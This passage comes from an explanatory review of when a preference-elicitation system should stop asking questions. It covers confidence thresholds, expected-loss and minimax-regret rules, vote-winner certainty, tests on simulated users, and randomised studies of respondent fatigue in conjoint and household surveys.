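The 95% threshold does as well as the full look-ahead plan, with the same total of 1.45. The reason comes from the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for problems such as deciding whether to accept a batch of goods. The test compares two hypotheses. After each observation, the tester calculates how much more probable the data so far are under one hypothesis than the other, and stops when this ratio passes an upper or lower limit.

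In the two-option example, the odds on A are the starting odds of 1.5 times this ratio, so limits on the ratio are equivalent to thresholds on the belief. A 95% threshold means odds of 19 to 1. The system reaches it when "A" answers lead by two, which gives odds of 1.5 × 4 × 4 = 24 to 1, or when "B" answers lead by three. "B" needs the larger lead because the starting odds favour A. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

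The best plan for the example must take the form of a threshold, for the following reasons:

1. The current belief is all that matters. Reliability and cost stay the same throughout, so the best action at a belief of 80% does not depend on how many answers it took to get there.
2. If the system stops and chooses A, its expected loss is 10 × (1 − p), where p is its belief in A. Plotted against p, this is a straight line that reaches zero at certainty.
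3. Any particular plan for continuing, such as "ask until one answer leads by two", also gives a straight line. Its expected loss is the average of what it loses if she prefers A and what it loses if she prefers B, weighted by p and 1 − p. The best plan at each belief is the lowest of all these lines, and together the lowest segments form a concave curve, one that never bends upwards.
4. At certainty, stopping loses nothing and continuing costs at least 0.3, so the line lies below the curve there. If a straight line lies below a concave curve at two points, it lies below it everywhere between them. The beliefs at which stopping is best therefore form one unbroken stretch that runs up to 100%, and the bottom of the stretch is the threshold.

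The same argument works for B. It also shows why the cost of a question determines the threshold. A higher cost raises the curve but not the line, so the stretch grows and the threshold falls.

| Cost of a question | A threshold that gives the best plan | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 99% | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 80% | 1.7 |

The right threshold depends only on the ratio of a question's cost to the harm of a wrong choice, so a designer who picks a threshold without thinking about costs is still making an assumption about that ratio. In this example, 95% is the right threshold only if a question costs between 1.6% and 3.3% of the harm of a wrong choice. A designer who uses 95% because it is the usual standard in statistics is assuming a ratio in that range, whether or not it fits her users.

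Wald's result applies to a choice between two hypotheses when every question has the same cost and every answer is equally reliable. With more than two options, a single number can't describe the belief, and a threshold on the leading option's probability alone may not be the best rule.

### When more answers do not help

A confidence threshold may never be reached if the available questions don't bear on the choice. Suppose a travel site must pick one of two hotels for a customer. The hotels differ only in their food, but the site can ask only about beaches and prices. People who prefer hotel A answer these questions the same way as people who prefer hotel B, so the site's belief that the customer prefers A stays at 60%. With a 95% threshold, the site never stops asking and loses 0.3 on every question. Under the value-of-information rule, the site picks hotel A at once, because every question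 has an EVOI of zero, and accepts the expected loss of 4.

Looking further ahead doesn't help here, unlike in the earlier case of the 80% belief. A confidence rule therefore needs either a cap on questions or a check that some series of questions could still change the choice.

Giordani and colleagues show that their model's prediction of a clinician's answer to a comparison can be quite uncertain even when the answer carries no information about which treatment is better. Their method scores such a comparison zero. A system that stopped only once it was confident about all of the clinician's preferences would keep asking it.

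Near-ties cause a milder version of the problem. In the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a utility difference of 1 makes each answer 73% reliable. A system that starts at 50% confidence and is given this reliability needs about six answers on average to become 95% confident. If the difference is 0.1, reliability drops to 52.5% and the average rises to about 540 answers. But a wrong choice then loses only 0.1, so the system asks the most questions where a mistake does the least harm. Asking more questions in hard cases makes sense in the two-option example because every wrong choice there loses 10.

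Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study a confidence rule of this kind for learning a reward model that puts every pair of responses in a collection in the right order. For each pair, their algorithm calculates a confidence interval for the difference between the two scores. It treats a pair as settled once the interval excludes zero, concentrates on the remaining pairs, and stops when none are left. They prove that every pair is then in the right order with a probability that the designer sets in advance.

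The number of answers this takes depends on how close the pairs are. Zhao and Jun consider d unrelated pairs, all with a difference of 1 except one, which has a small difference ε. A simpler version of their method needs on the order of d + 1/ε² answers. A method that narrows all the intervals evenly needs on the order of d/ε², because it keeps collecting answers about pairs that are already settled. With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the first method needs 200 answers, half of them about the nearly tied pair, and the second needs 10,000.

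The guarantee holds only if no pair is exactly tied, since a tied pair's interval would always include zero and the algorithm would never stop. The proof also needs a final set of answers to questions that did not depend on earlier answers, so the algorithm asks every question from its main phase a second time. The simpler version avoids this repetition, but it drops the stopping rule and runs for a fixed budget.

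### Stopping when the expected loss is small

One way to deal with near-ties is to set the threshold on the expected loss instead of on the probability of being wrong. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, stop when the expected utility loss falls below a level chosen in advance. For a recommended option d, this is

expected loss = average over u of [EU(best option for u) − EU(d)],

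where u ranges over the person's possible utility functions, weighted by the posterior, and each EU is calculated with that u. When every mistake loses the same amount, the rule is simply a confidence threshold. In the two-option example the expected loss is 10 × (1 − p), so stopping at 0.5 means stopping at 95%. When two options are nearly tied, however, the expected loss is small from the start and the system can stop straight away.

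The expected loss also limits the average value of further questions, because even learning her preferences perfectly would gain the system no more than this amount. Once the expected loss is below the cost of a single question, no series of questions is worth asking. In the two-option example, this happens at 97% confidence. The best plan stops a little earlier, by 94%, because real answers are less informative than perfect knowledge.

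Chajewska and colleagues estimate the loss by simulation. They draw many utility functions from the posterior, find the best choice for each, and average how much worse the current recommendation would be. They tested the rule on prenatal diagnosis, where a pregnant woman can have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities or no test. Both tests can cause a miscarriage, so the best choice depends on how she feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. The model had 108 possible outcomes, and the utilities came from an earlier study of 51 women who were considering a test.

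With the looser of two thresholds, the system asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age. The average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stricter threshold required 5.9 to 9.0 questions and reduced the average loss to between 0.001 and 0.015. The predicted loss was usually higher than the actual loss, so the rule tended to stop late. But the worst loss under the looser threshold was 0.28, so a rule that controls the average loss can still serve a woman with unusual preferences badly.

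The test also showed how well-chosen questions can make later answers less reliable. Each question asked the woman to choose between a gamble and a sure outcome, which is hardest near her indifference point, the odds at which she would find the two equally good. The first question was 0.41 away from that point on average, the second 0.21 and the third 0.13. The average over 20 questions was 0.21, so the distance did not keep shrinking. When questions move closer to the indifference point, the third answer is therefore more likely to be wrong than the first, even if the person isn't tired.

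### Minimax regret

Confidence and expected loss both depend on a prior, which may be little more than a guess if the designer has no data on similar people. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier don't use a prior when they judge a decision. They keep a set of utility functions consistent with the answers so far, and treat none as more likely than another. An option's regret under one of these functions is how much worse it is than the best option under that function, and its maximum regret is the largest regret across the set. The system recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret, and this smallest value is the minimax regret. Questioning can stop when the minimax regret falls to an acceptable level, or when the next question would not reduce it enough to justify the cost of asking.

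Suppose a woman is choosing between three flats, and the system doesn't know how much weight w she gives to location as opposed to price. Flat X scores 10 for location and 0 for price, flat Y scores 0 and 8, and flat Z scores 6 and 5. Their utilities are then

X = 10w, Y = 8(1 − w), Z = 5 + w,

with w anywhere between 0 and 1. The table gives each flat's maximum regret, with the smallest in bold.

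| Answers so far | Possible w | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 8 | 10 | **4** |
| "X or Z?" – "X" | 5/9 to 1 | **0** | 10 | 4 |
| "X or Z?" – "Z" | 0 to 5/9 | 8 | **2** | 3 |
| … then "Y or Z?" – "Y" | 0 to 1/3 | 8 | **0** | 3 |
| … then "Y or Z?" – "Z" | 1/3 to 5/9 | 2 | 2 | **0** |

Before any questions, Z is the safest choice. It loses 4 if she cares only about location, and less otherwise. If she prefers X to Z, then w is above 5/9, X is the best flat for her, and the session can end. If she prefers Z to X, the regret falls only to 2, and the recommendation moves to Y even though she has just chosen Z. Her answer rules out that she cares mostly about location, which was the main argument against Y. Z could still lose 3 if she cares only about price, while Y can lose at most 2. A second question, "Y or Z?", then brings the regret to zero whichever she chooses.

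The number of questions depends on how much regret the designer will accept. With a regret limit of 4, the system asks no questions. With a limit of 2 it asks one, and with a limit of 0 it asks one or two.

A worst-case bound can be much larger than the average loss. If every value of w were equally likely, choosing Z at the start would lose 1.39 on average, about a third of the bound. Wang and Boutilier found the same gap in simulated auctions with three goods for sale and 27 possible decisions. After five questions, the recommended decision was on average less than 0.1 worse than the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the bound took about 20 questions to fall below 0.1. A designer who uses the bound to decide when to stop therefore asks about 15 extra questions to get a guarantee, usually without improving the decision much. The guarantee may be worth the extra questions when choosing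 a medical treatment, but hardly when recommending a film.

A regret rule can also stop too soon because of how it chooses questions. Such a cautious method would most naturally ask the question whose less helpful answer reduces the regret the most. But often every question has one possible answer that doesn't reduce the regret at all, so all questions score zero and the system stops, even if the other answer would have helped a great deal. In the auction tests, this happened within five questions in every run, with the average bound still at 0.8 and the actual regret at 0.3.

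Wang and Boutilier's best method weights the two answers by how likely they are, under a rough assumption about people's utilities. They proved that it never gets stuck in this way. It reintroduces a prior, but only to choose the questions. If the assumption is wrong, the system may ask more questions than necessary, but the bound still holds.

### When an answer is wrong

The bound holds only if every answer is correct. Suppose the woman's true w is 0.9, so that X is worth 9 to her, Z 5.9 and Y only 0.8. She misreads the first question and answers "Z". The system then permanently rules out values of w above 5/9, including the true one. She answers the second question correctly, preferring Z to Y, and the system recommends Z with a regret bound of 0. Her actual regret is 3.1. If the designer had accepted a regret of 2, the system would have stopped after the first answer and recommended Y,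 which is worth 8.2 less to her than X.

The two-option example leaves little room for compromise. If the system treats answers as certain, one answer brings its regret bound to 0, although the expected loss is still 2.0. Adding the cost of the question brings the total to 2.30, which is worse than the total with a fixed budget of three questions. If the system allows for mistakes, no answer rules out either preference, and the bound stays at 10 however many questions it asks.

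In *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) used simulations to measure how wrong answers affect the regret method. The system had to find the best of 1,000 alternatives for a simulated user who answered wrongly 10% of the time. With three criteria to weigh, the regret method asked 4.6 questions on average and found the best alternative in 60% of trials. With six criteria, it asked 16.7 questions and succeeded in 28%. These success rates are unsurprising, because at this error rate even five answers in a row are all correct only 59% of the time. A near miss counted as a failure, so the figures may overstate the harm to the user. But on the same task, a Bayesian method that stopped when the expected loss fell below 0.001 succeeded in 97–100% of trials, though it needed 12 to 36 questions, two to three times as many as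 the regret method.

Escamocher and colleagues also propose a rule that tolerates mistaken answers without needing a prior. The system starts with several thousand possible sets of weights for the criteria and counts how many of the user's answers contradict each set. It keeps every set whose count is within two of the lowest, and stops when the same alternative is best under all of them. The rule found the best alternative in 97–100% of trials, with about as many questions as the Bayesian method. It took 0.04 seconds per question, compared with several seconds for the Bayesian method.

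In the two-option example, this rule stops when one answer leads by three, which makes it a form of Wald's test that ignores the prior. It asks 4.8 questions on average and chooses wrongly 1.5% of the time, for a total of 1.61. That is better than the best fixed budget and a little worse than the 95% threshold. Running the rule doesn't require a figure for reliability, but setting the tolerance well does. With a tolerance of two, Escamocher and colleagues' success rate fell to 94% when 20% of answers were wrong and to 88% when 25% were. They advise a larger tolerance for less reliable users, which means more questions.

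### Certainty about the winner of a vote

A system that asks a group about its preferences must also weigh certainty against the number of questions. Shah and Yu (2026), in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, study a system that asks voters for their favourite alternative, then their second favourite, and so on. It can question any voter at any point, and it guarantees zero regret by stopping only when no further answers could change the winner.

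Shah and Yu use the competitive ratio to measure how many questions such a system wastes. This is the worst-case ratio of the number of questions it asks to the smallest number that would have proved the result to someone who already knew every vote. For plurality voting, where the alternative with the most first places wins, the best possible ratio is 2. With 100 voters, nobody can prove a winner by asking fewer than 50, because the rest might all choose the same other alternative. Asking everyone therefore takes at most twice the minimum. No method can guarantee a lower ratio, since the first 50 voters asked might choose A and the next 49 B. The system then has to ask the last voter too, and if that voter chooses A, asking only the 51 voters who chose A would have been enough.

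Other voting rules can waste more:

- Under k-approval, each voter's top k alternatives get a point each. For k of 2 or more, the best possible ratio is k.
- Under the Borda count, alternatives get more points the higher a voter ranks them. No method can guarantee a ratio below 3, and the best guarantee that Shah and Yu found grows with the square root of the number of alternatives.
- Condorcet methods elect any alternative that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. Here the ratio grows in proportion to the number of alternatives. The result may depend on a few voters who rank the two front-runners at the very bottom, and the system may have to go through nearly everyone's full ranking to find them.

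Real votes are much easier than these worst cases. Shah and Yu tested a method in which voters are asked for one rank at a time and skipped once they have placed every alternative that could still win. On more than 7,000 sets of real rankings from PrefLib, a public collection of preference data, the method typically took about twice the minimum number of questions. This ratio did not clearly rise with the number of alternatives, even for the Condorcet methods.

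Even the minimum can be more than a decision needs, because the system stops only when the result is certain. Suppose A leads B by 40 votes to 20 in a plurality vote, with 40 voters still to ask. If each of them is equally likely to choose either, the chance that B catches up is about one in 900. The system must still question about 20 more people before A's win is certain. An expected-loss rule would stop much sooner, unless the loss from choosing the wrong winner were very large.

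## Simulated users: how the rules perform in tests

Researchers mostly test stopping rules on simulated users, which are programs that answer questions using preset preferences and a response model. Because the researchers know these preferences, they can measure exactly how good the final decision is. They can also keep asking questions after the rule would have stopped, to see what the extra answers add, and repeat the session many times.

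A simulation can show how a rule behaves when its response model is right, and how badly it fails when the model is wrong in a way the tester has chosen. It can't show how much people mind being asked or whether they tire, because the tester has to assume the penalty for each question and how fast, if at all, the answers get worse over time.

### Robots that learn from comparisons

Bıyık and colleagues tested their information-gain rule on four simulated tasks:

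- an abstract control problem with six state variables
- a car that shares the road with another vehicle
- a robot that tosses an object into baskets
- a robot arm that reaches for a target among obstacles.

In each task, the user compares two possible movements. The user's preferences are a set of weights on features of the movement, such as the car's speed and its distance from the other vehicle. Bıyık and colleagues drew the weights at random and generated the answers with the logistic model. The learning system used the same model, so its assumptions about the user were exactly right.

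They made a question cheaper when the two movements differed mainly in one feature, since such a question may be easier to interpret:

cost = ε − (largest feature difference − second-largest feature difference).

The researchers tuned the constant ε on 100 simulated users so that the rule would stop where learning levelled off. They measured learning by how closely the direction of the estimated weights matched that of the true weights, with 1 as a perfect match, and considered learning level when scores were within 0.02 of one another. They then tested the constant on 100 new simulated users. In all four tasks, the rule stopped close to the point where total information gained minus total cost was highest. The result was similar when every question cost the same.

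This is a weak test because the rule and the score use the same cost. The rule stops when the next question's expected gain falls below its cost, and if gains shrink steadily, the running total of gains minus costs peaks at about that point. The test does show that a constant tuned on one group works for another group drawn in the same way. But the tuning checks only for a lack of change, so a system stuck at a poor score for three questions would count as finished.

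Bıyık and colleagues also ran studies with people, 15 on the car and tossing tasks and 12 on a physical robot arm. These studies tested the method of choosing questions but not the stopping rule, because every participant answered a fixed 30 questions. Half the questions were chosen by information gain and half by volume removal, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and on the car and tossing tasks they preferred the behaviour the system learned from their answers to those questions.

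They also show little about fatigue. Participants ranked the features before they started, to encourage consistent answers, so they may have answered more consistently than ordinary users. They rated the ease of every question, but the paper gives only averages over the whole session, so readers can't tell whether questions felt harder towards the end.

### How much an adaptive rule saves

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek compared an adaptive rule with fixed budgets. Their simulated users state how many times better one alternative is than another. The system starts with as many comparisons as there are alternatives, and can then ask for up to twice that many more. It stops earlier if there is at most a 10% chance that its choice is more than 5% worse than the best alternative. Each row of the table shows the results of 1,000 sessions. An error of 1.16 means that a typical answer is too high or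 too low by a factor of 1.16.

| Alternatives | Typical error | Extra questions asked | Sessions that reached the cap | Choice more than 5% worse, if stopped before the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.16 | 14.0 of 22 | 32% | 0.4% |
| 11 | 1.35 | 16.4 of 22 | 49% | 1.8% |
| 11 | 1.65 | 18.2 of 22 | 64% | 7.6% |
| 15 | 1.16 | 20.2 of 30 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 1.35 | 23.7 of 30 | 51% | 3.5% |
| 15 | 1.65 | 26.6 of 30 | 72% | 9.5% |

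The rule saved between 11% and 36% of the extra questions, and its error rate stayed within its 10% limit. Staying within the limit depended on a cautious starting assumption about how noisy the answers were. With a more optimistic assumption, the error rate at the highest noise level rose to about 17%. The system adjusts its estimate of the noise when answers contradict each other, but in a short session it has few answers to learn from.

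In Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's tests, the adaptive rule had a small advantage over a fixed budget. They compared it with budgets that used at least as many questions on average. In three of 12 comparisons, all at the lowest noise level, it found the best alternative significantly more often, and the fixed budget never did significantly better. In the two-option example, by contrast, stopping at a 90% threshold led to little more than half as many mistakes as a fixed budget of three questions. The cap probably explains part of the difference. At the highest noise level, about two-thirds of sessions reached the cap, and a session that does so is as long as one with a fixed budget.

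Testing on recorded answers from real people is a step closer to real use. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) replayed answers from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and trust. Their system picks a question, looks up the respondent's answer, and uses the answers it has so far to predict the rest. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal less than a set fraction of what the first one did.

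On average, the system stopped after 8.1 of 131 questions, having achieved 93.5% of the improvement in accuracy that a respondent's full set of answers would bring. However, it could ask at most ten questions, so the stopping rule itself saved only about two. Most of the reduction in questions came from choosing good ones, since the first two alone brought 70% of the improvement.

Xu and colleagues also tried the usual rule from computerised adaptive testing, which stops when the standard error of a person's estimated position on a scale falls below 0.30. The same threshold gave three very different results:

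- On the World Values Survey it stopped after 6.7 questions with only 31% of the improvement. Asking more would have helped little, because the method places everyone on a single scale and its accuracy barely rose with further answers. It had measured precisely something that predicts little.
- On PrimeX, a survey of opinions and beliefs about the world, the median standard error never fell below 0.61, so the rule asked almost all of the ten questions allowed.
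- On simulated food preferences it worked well, stopping after 10 of 20 comparisons with 93% of the improvement the method could achieve with all 20.

Xu and colleagues' own rule stopped after about eight questions on PrimeX, when the system had achieved 62.5% of the possible improvement. Like the levelling-off test for ε, the rule detects that progress has slowed, which can happen long before the system has enough information.

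Replaying answers also separates them from the conditions in which people gave them. The system may use the last answer a respondent gave in the original survey as the second answer in the simulated session. If she was tired by then, the effects of her fatigue appear too early in the simulation.

### Checking predictions against new answers

A system can also judge its progress by testing its predictions. Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn (2008), in *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling*, did this for classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort items into categories. They define the total cost as

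total cost = expected error rate + γ × number of labels,

where γ is the price of a label. If γ is 0.001, a label is worth buying only if it is expected to lower the error rate by at least a tenth of a percentage point.

The difficulty is to predict that fall. Their procedure assumes that the error rate drops from a known starting level towards an unknown final one, along one of several kinds of curve, some steeper than others. It then repeats these steps:

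1. Pick an example at random, buy its label, and check whether the current classifier would have got it right.
2. Use the result and Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the curves and the final error rate.
3. Stop if the next label is expected to lower the error rate by less than γ. Otherwise, train the classifier on the new example and continue.

The tests used recorded labels for 569 breast-cancer cases and 4,601 emails, some of them spam. For each label price, the rule was compared with the best stopping time, found afterwards from separate test data. As labels got cheaper, the rule bought more of them at about the right rate, but it usually stopped somewhat early. In most runs, the extra cost was at most about half of the lowest possible cost on the emails, and at most two to five times the lowest cost on the cancer data. The comparison is harsh because the best stopping time benefits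 from random dips in the test error that no rule could foresee. The small size of the cancer data set also made improvements hard to measure.

A preference system could use the same idea by asking some randomly chosen comparisons and checking how often it predicts the answers. This would test whether its posterior is accurate, but it would use up questions. When Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn chose half of their examples at random and half near the classifier's boundary between categories, error on the emails was lowest after about 1,300 labels instead of 2,400. With their practical stopping rule, however, the total cost was mostly not significantly different from that of purely random selection.

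The highest achievable accuracy is also lower for preferences, because people's answers vary. In Xu and colleagues' simulated food data, even a system that knew each person's tastes exactly could predict only 66% of their choices, so a rule to stop at 90% accuracy would never end the questioning.

### When preferences change or the model is wrong

The tests so far gave the simulated users fixed preferences. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, doubted that people have fixed preferences on moral questions, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. Citing human data on repeated moral choices, they suggested that people may work out their views as they answer.

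The researchers simulated 50 people for each set-up. Most scored each patient by a weighted sum of features, such as years spent waiting and number of dependants. Two methods chose questions based on earlier answers. One picked the comparison with the highest information gain, and the other picked the comparison closest to a tie under its current model. A third method asked random questions. After up to 50 answers, the researchers checked how well each method predicted 1,000 new choices. Both targeted methods beat random questions when preferences were stable, answers had no noise and the model was right.

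| Complication | Targeted questions beat random ones | Little or no advantage, or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences change once | Small changes; larger ones with 5 features, using information gain, especially if early | Large changes with 10 features, after 20 or 30 questions |
| The system assumes a weighted sum, but the person reasons differently | Few interactions between features, or few features hidden from the system | If-then rules, many interactions or many hidden features |
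| Random error in each answer | Information gain, even with a lot of error | The near-tie method, with a lot of error |
| Weights vary from question to question | Very small variation | Almost every level tested |

A late change in preferences does the most harm because targeted questions build on earlier answers. By question 30, the system has stopped asking about matters that earlier answers seemed to settle, and the person may have since changed her mind about them. Random questions still cover these matters by chance.

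The last two rows show that the kind of noise matters as well as the amount. Random error in the answers matters less when the two patients are very different, so a system can get clearer answers by asking about such pairs. If the weights vary, making the patients more different in the same respects also magnifies that variation, so the answers are no clearer.

A stopping rule that relies on the posterior has the same weakness as the targeted questions, although Keswani and colleagues didn't test stopping rules. Once the posterior is narrow, another answer seems to add little, even if the early answers no longer hold.

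In the two-option example, suppose someone will settle on B but answers the first three questions as if she preferred A. With a 95% threshold, 64% of sessions end after her first two answers are both "A", before she has made up her mind. Across all sessions, the system chooses wrongly 71% of the time, although its posterior probability of error is never above 4% when it stops.

A fixed budget solves the problem only if it is large enough. The system chooses wrongly 90% of the time with three questions, because they all come before the user changes her mind, and 37% of the time with seven. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring some of the early answers when a designer expects them to be unstable. Ignoring the first three here and then applying the 95% threshold would reduce the error rate to 6%, but would take three more questions. The designer also has to know in advance how long people's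 preferences take to settle. The simulations can't show this, and Keswani and colleagues call for studies with people.

### Trials with people

People have used a system that decides when it has learned enough, but they taught it by demonstration. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), participants showed a robot the behaviour they wanted in a simple grid world and a driving task, giving one demonstration at a time until the robot declared that it had enough. The researchers tried three ways of making that decision. Participants then rated the learned behaviour from 1 to 5 for how well it matched their demonstrations and intentions. These ratings measure whether the robot had learned enough when it stopped, but not whether people would have liked a shorter session.

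Regret-based questioning has also been tested with real users. In *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2010) studied 40 people using a system that helps students find rented accommodation. They examined how effective the questioning was and whether users understood and accepted minimax regret as a basis for recommendations. Users who accept the reasoning behind a recommendation may still think the system asked too much.

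No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to either an adaptive stopping rule or a fixed number of preference questions. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek say the main next step for their method is to validate it with people. They propose comparing the number of questions, time, accuracy and perceived effort under their method with those under a fixed sequence of questions.

Accuracy would be the hardest of these to measure. Researchers would know the right answers if participants judged something objective, such as the areas of shapes, but that would not test preferences. For preferences, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek suggest checking the result against a complete set of comparisons or against direct ratings. But a complete set can require more than a hundred comparisons, so this benchmark would depend on how well people answer late in a long session.

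## Randomised experiments on length and question position

People may answer late questions worse than early ones because they are tired, or because the late questions are harder. These causes are especially hard to tell apart in adaptive systems, where later questions can involve closer choices, as in Chajewska and colleagues' work on prenatal testing.

Randomising the order of questions separates the two explanations. If everyone answers the same questions in a different random order, each question comes early for some people and late for others, so researchers can compare early and late answers to the same question. In some experiments, researchers instead generate each question at random, so the thirtieth is no harder on average than the first.

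Practice may improve people's answers while tiredness makes them worse, and the experiment measures only the net effect. People who quit never reach the late questions, so the late answers come only from those willing to continue.

### Thirty choices in a row

In conjoint experiments, people choose between two profiles, such as two political candidates, whose features vary at random. Researchers use the choices to estimate how much each feature matters. In *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, Ham, Imai and Janson (2022) say that each person usually makes 5 to 10 choices, and they discuss an experiment that raised the number to 30.

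In that 2015 experiment, 4,921 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose between pairs of hypothetical candidates for US president. They earned $1.25 each, which suggests that sessions lasted minutes rather than hours. Each candidate had between 4 and 20 features, always including education and party. A feature's effect is the average change it makes in the probability that people choose the candidate. Explained variance is the share of the variation in choices that education and party together account for.

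| | First choice | Second choice | Thirtieth choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of party | 0.263 | 0.238 | 0.233 |
| Effect of education | 0.186 | 0.152 | 0.140 |
| Explained variance | 0.104 | 0.079 | 0.075 |

Most of the decline came between the first choice and the second, which is too soon for fatigue to be the cause. Very few people dropped out, so the late answers came from almost the same group as the early ones. The researchers found the same pattern among 1,613 people from a commercial survey panel.

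Between the second choice and the thirtieth, the effect of party shrank by 2% and that of education by 8%. If tired people had begun to answer some questions at random, both effects would have shrunk in proportion to the share of questions they answered that way. That share would be roughly 2–8%, and someone whose answers were 80% reliable at the second choice would be 78–79% reliable at the thirtieth. Each effect has a standard error of 0.01, so the true fall could be zero or a few times larger.

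The effect of education mostly persisted, as did those of other features such as age, military service and policy positions. This suggests that tired respondents were not simply picking their own party's candidate, a shortcut that would have kept the effect of party high. The bigger limitation is that the respondents were practised survey-takers choosing between familiar kinds of options. The researchers thought fatigue might set in sooner if people had to compare, for example, complex policy proposals.

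Ham and colleagues developed a formal test for fatigue. Its null hypothesis is that a person would answer a given comparison the same way wherever it came in the session. The test measures how much the effects of the features change with the question number, on the theory that a tiring person pays attention to fewer and fewer features, and checks whether the change is larger than chance would produce. They applied the test to 1,396 people who each compared five pairs of immigrants and 1,583 people who each compared ten pairs of candidates. Neither set of answers showed evidence of fatigue (p = 0.45 and 0.66).

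They also tested the usual response model's assumption that the previous question does not affect the current answer. Again they found no clear evidence of an effect (p = 0.12 and 0.97), but such tests can miss small effects, and these two cover at most ten questions.

### Whether errors grow during a session

Transport economists have studied the same problem for decades because they use repeated choices to estimate what people would pay for a faster journey. They measure error by the "scale" of the answers, which is the β of the logistic response model. A falling scale means that choices are becoming more random.

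In 1994, Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly found that scale fell significantly over a survey of up to 16 choices, and many researchers have cited their result as a reason to keep surveys short. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) re-examined it in *Not bored yet*, using five surveys that gave each person 8 to 16 choices in random order. The table covers four of these surveys, some of which had several groups of respondents. The last column converts scale into the reliability of a choice between two options that would have been 80% reliable at the start.

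| Group | Choices each | Scale at the last choice (first = 1) | Reliability at the last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll road, first sample | 8 | 1.00 | 80% |
| Atlanta toll road, second sample | 8 | 1.17 | 84% |
| Atlanta toll road, third sample | 8 | 1.23 | 85% |
| British rail travel | 15 | 1.61 | 90% |
| Danish commuters | 8 | 1.21 | 84% |
| Other Danish travellers | 8 | 0.61 | 70% |
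| Sydney commuters | 16 | 1.34 | 87% |
| Other Sydney travellers | 16 | 1.09 | 82% |

Only three of these changes are statistically significant: the rises in the second and third Atlanta samples, and the fall among the other Danish travellers. In the fifth survey, of 304 Australian commuters who made 16 choices each, Hess and colleagues saw possible signs of learning but no signs of fatigue. More elaborate models, which allow preferences to differ between people, didn't show a steady decline either.

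The scale fell in the Danish study because travellers picked the left-hand option so often on the first question that travel time had no significant effect on their choices. Their first answers were therefore easy to predict, but weak evidence of their preferences. The scale dropped to 0.35 on the second question, then rose to 0.61 by the eighth. A high scale is a sign of reliable answers only if people are responding to the options rather than to their position on the screen.

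Hess and colleagues point to the 1994 survey's design to explain its different result. The survey drew nine alternatives for each person and kept pairing them until it could infer the person's full ranking, so the same alternatives could come up repeatedly, and people may have become bored. Many preference elicitation systems also repeat alternatives. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's procedure, for example, can ask for up to 45 comparisons of 15 alternatives, in which case each alternative appears six times on average.

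The other studies that Hess and colleagues review report conflicting results. Two found that answers improved at first and then got worse, after about six choices in one study and nine in the other. Another found that the last of 16 answers was the most reliable. A fourth gave people 5, 9, 13 or 17 choices to make. Compared with people given five, those given nine answered more consistently, but those given 17 had slightly more random error. Many of these studies may have asked everyone the questions in the same order, in which case a run of hard questions could look like fatigue.

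Changes of this size hardly matter for estimating what a group prefers on average. In the first Atlanta sample, Hess and colleagues estimated the value of an hour's travel time at $11.45 when they assumed a constant scale and $11.44 when they let it vary. Among Danish commuters, the two estimates were 55.5 and 53.4 kroner.

The weights that people gave to time, cost and other features were less stable. In eight of the nine groups, a separate model for each question fitted significantly better than a single model in which only the scale could change. Most of these changes followed no trend, but some did. In the third Atlanta sample, for example, people cared more about tolls and travel time as they answered more questions. Hess and colleagues suggest that people may be discovering their true preferences. Randomising the question order lets researchers tell that the weights changed, but not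 whether the early or late weights are closer to what a person would want on reflection.

*Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) examined inconsistency directly in an experiment on altruistic choices and found that participants did not become less consistent over the session. One group reported being slightly more tired than the other (4.8 against 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 10), but the difference was not statistically significant, and inconsistency followed the same pattern in both groups. A person who says she is tired may therefore still give usable answers, and a system that ends the session for that reason alone may improve her comfort more than the quality of the data.

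### Interviews that last for hours

Household surveys in poorer countries have produced much stronger evidence of fatigue. In *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) studied about 5,600 people in rural Liberia and Malawi, most of whom they interviewed twice. The interviews averaged about two and a half hours and covered subjects such as farming, savings, food and health. The opening and closing sections were the same for everyone, and the researchers randomised the order of the three blocks of sections in between.

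To compare people who reached the food questions early with people who reached them late, the researchers used only the differences in timing that came from the random order of the blocks, a method economists call instrumental variables. Other differences in timing could have biased the comparison, because a household that grows many crops takes longer to get through the farming questions and may also buy different food.

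The results depended on how the interviewer asked:

- **Open questions**, such as how many gifts or loans of money the person had received in the past month. One more hour of interview reduced the number of items by 26–64% in four of five categories. The fifth, membership of one kind of savings group, did not change.
- **Fixed lists**, in which the interviewer asked about each item in turn. One more hour made people 10–19% less likely to report an item in four of nine categories, including food and household shocks. The other five showed no significant change.

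Missing items also lowered the totals. Reported spending on food fell by 25% per hour, from an average of about $16.

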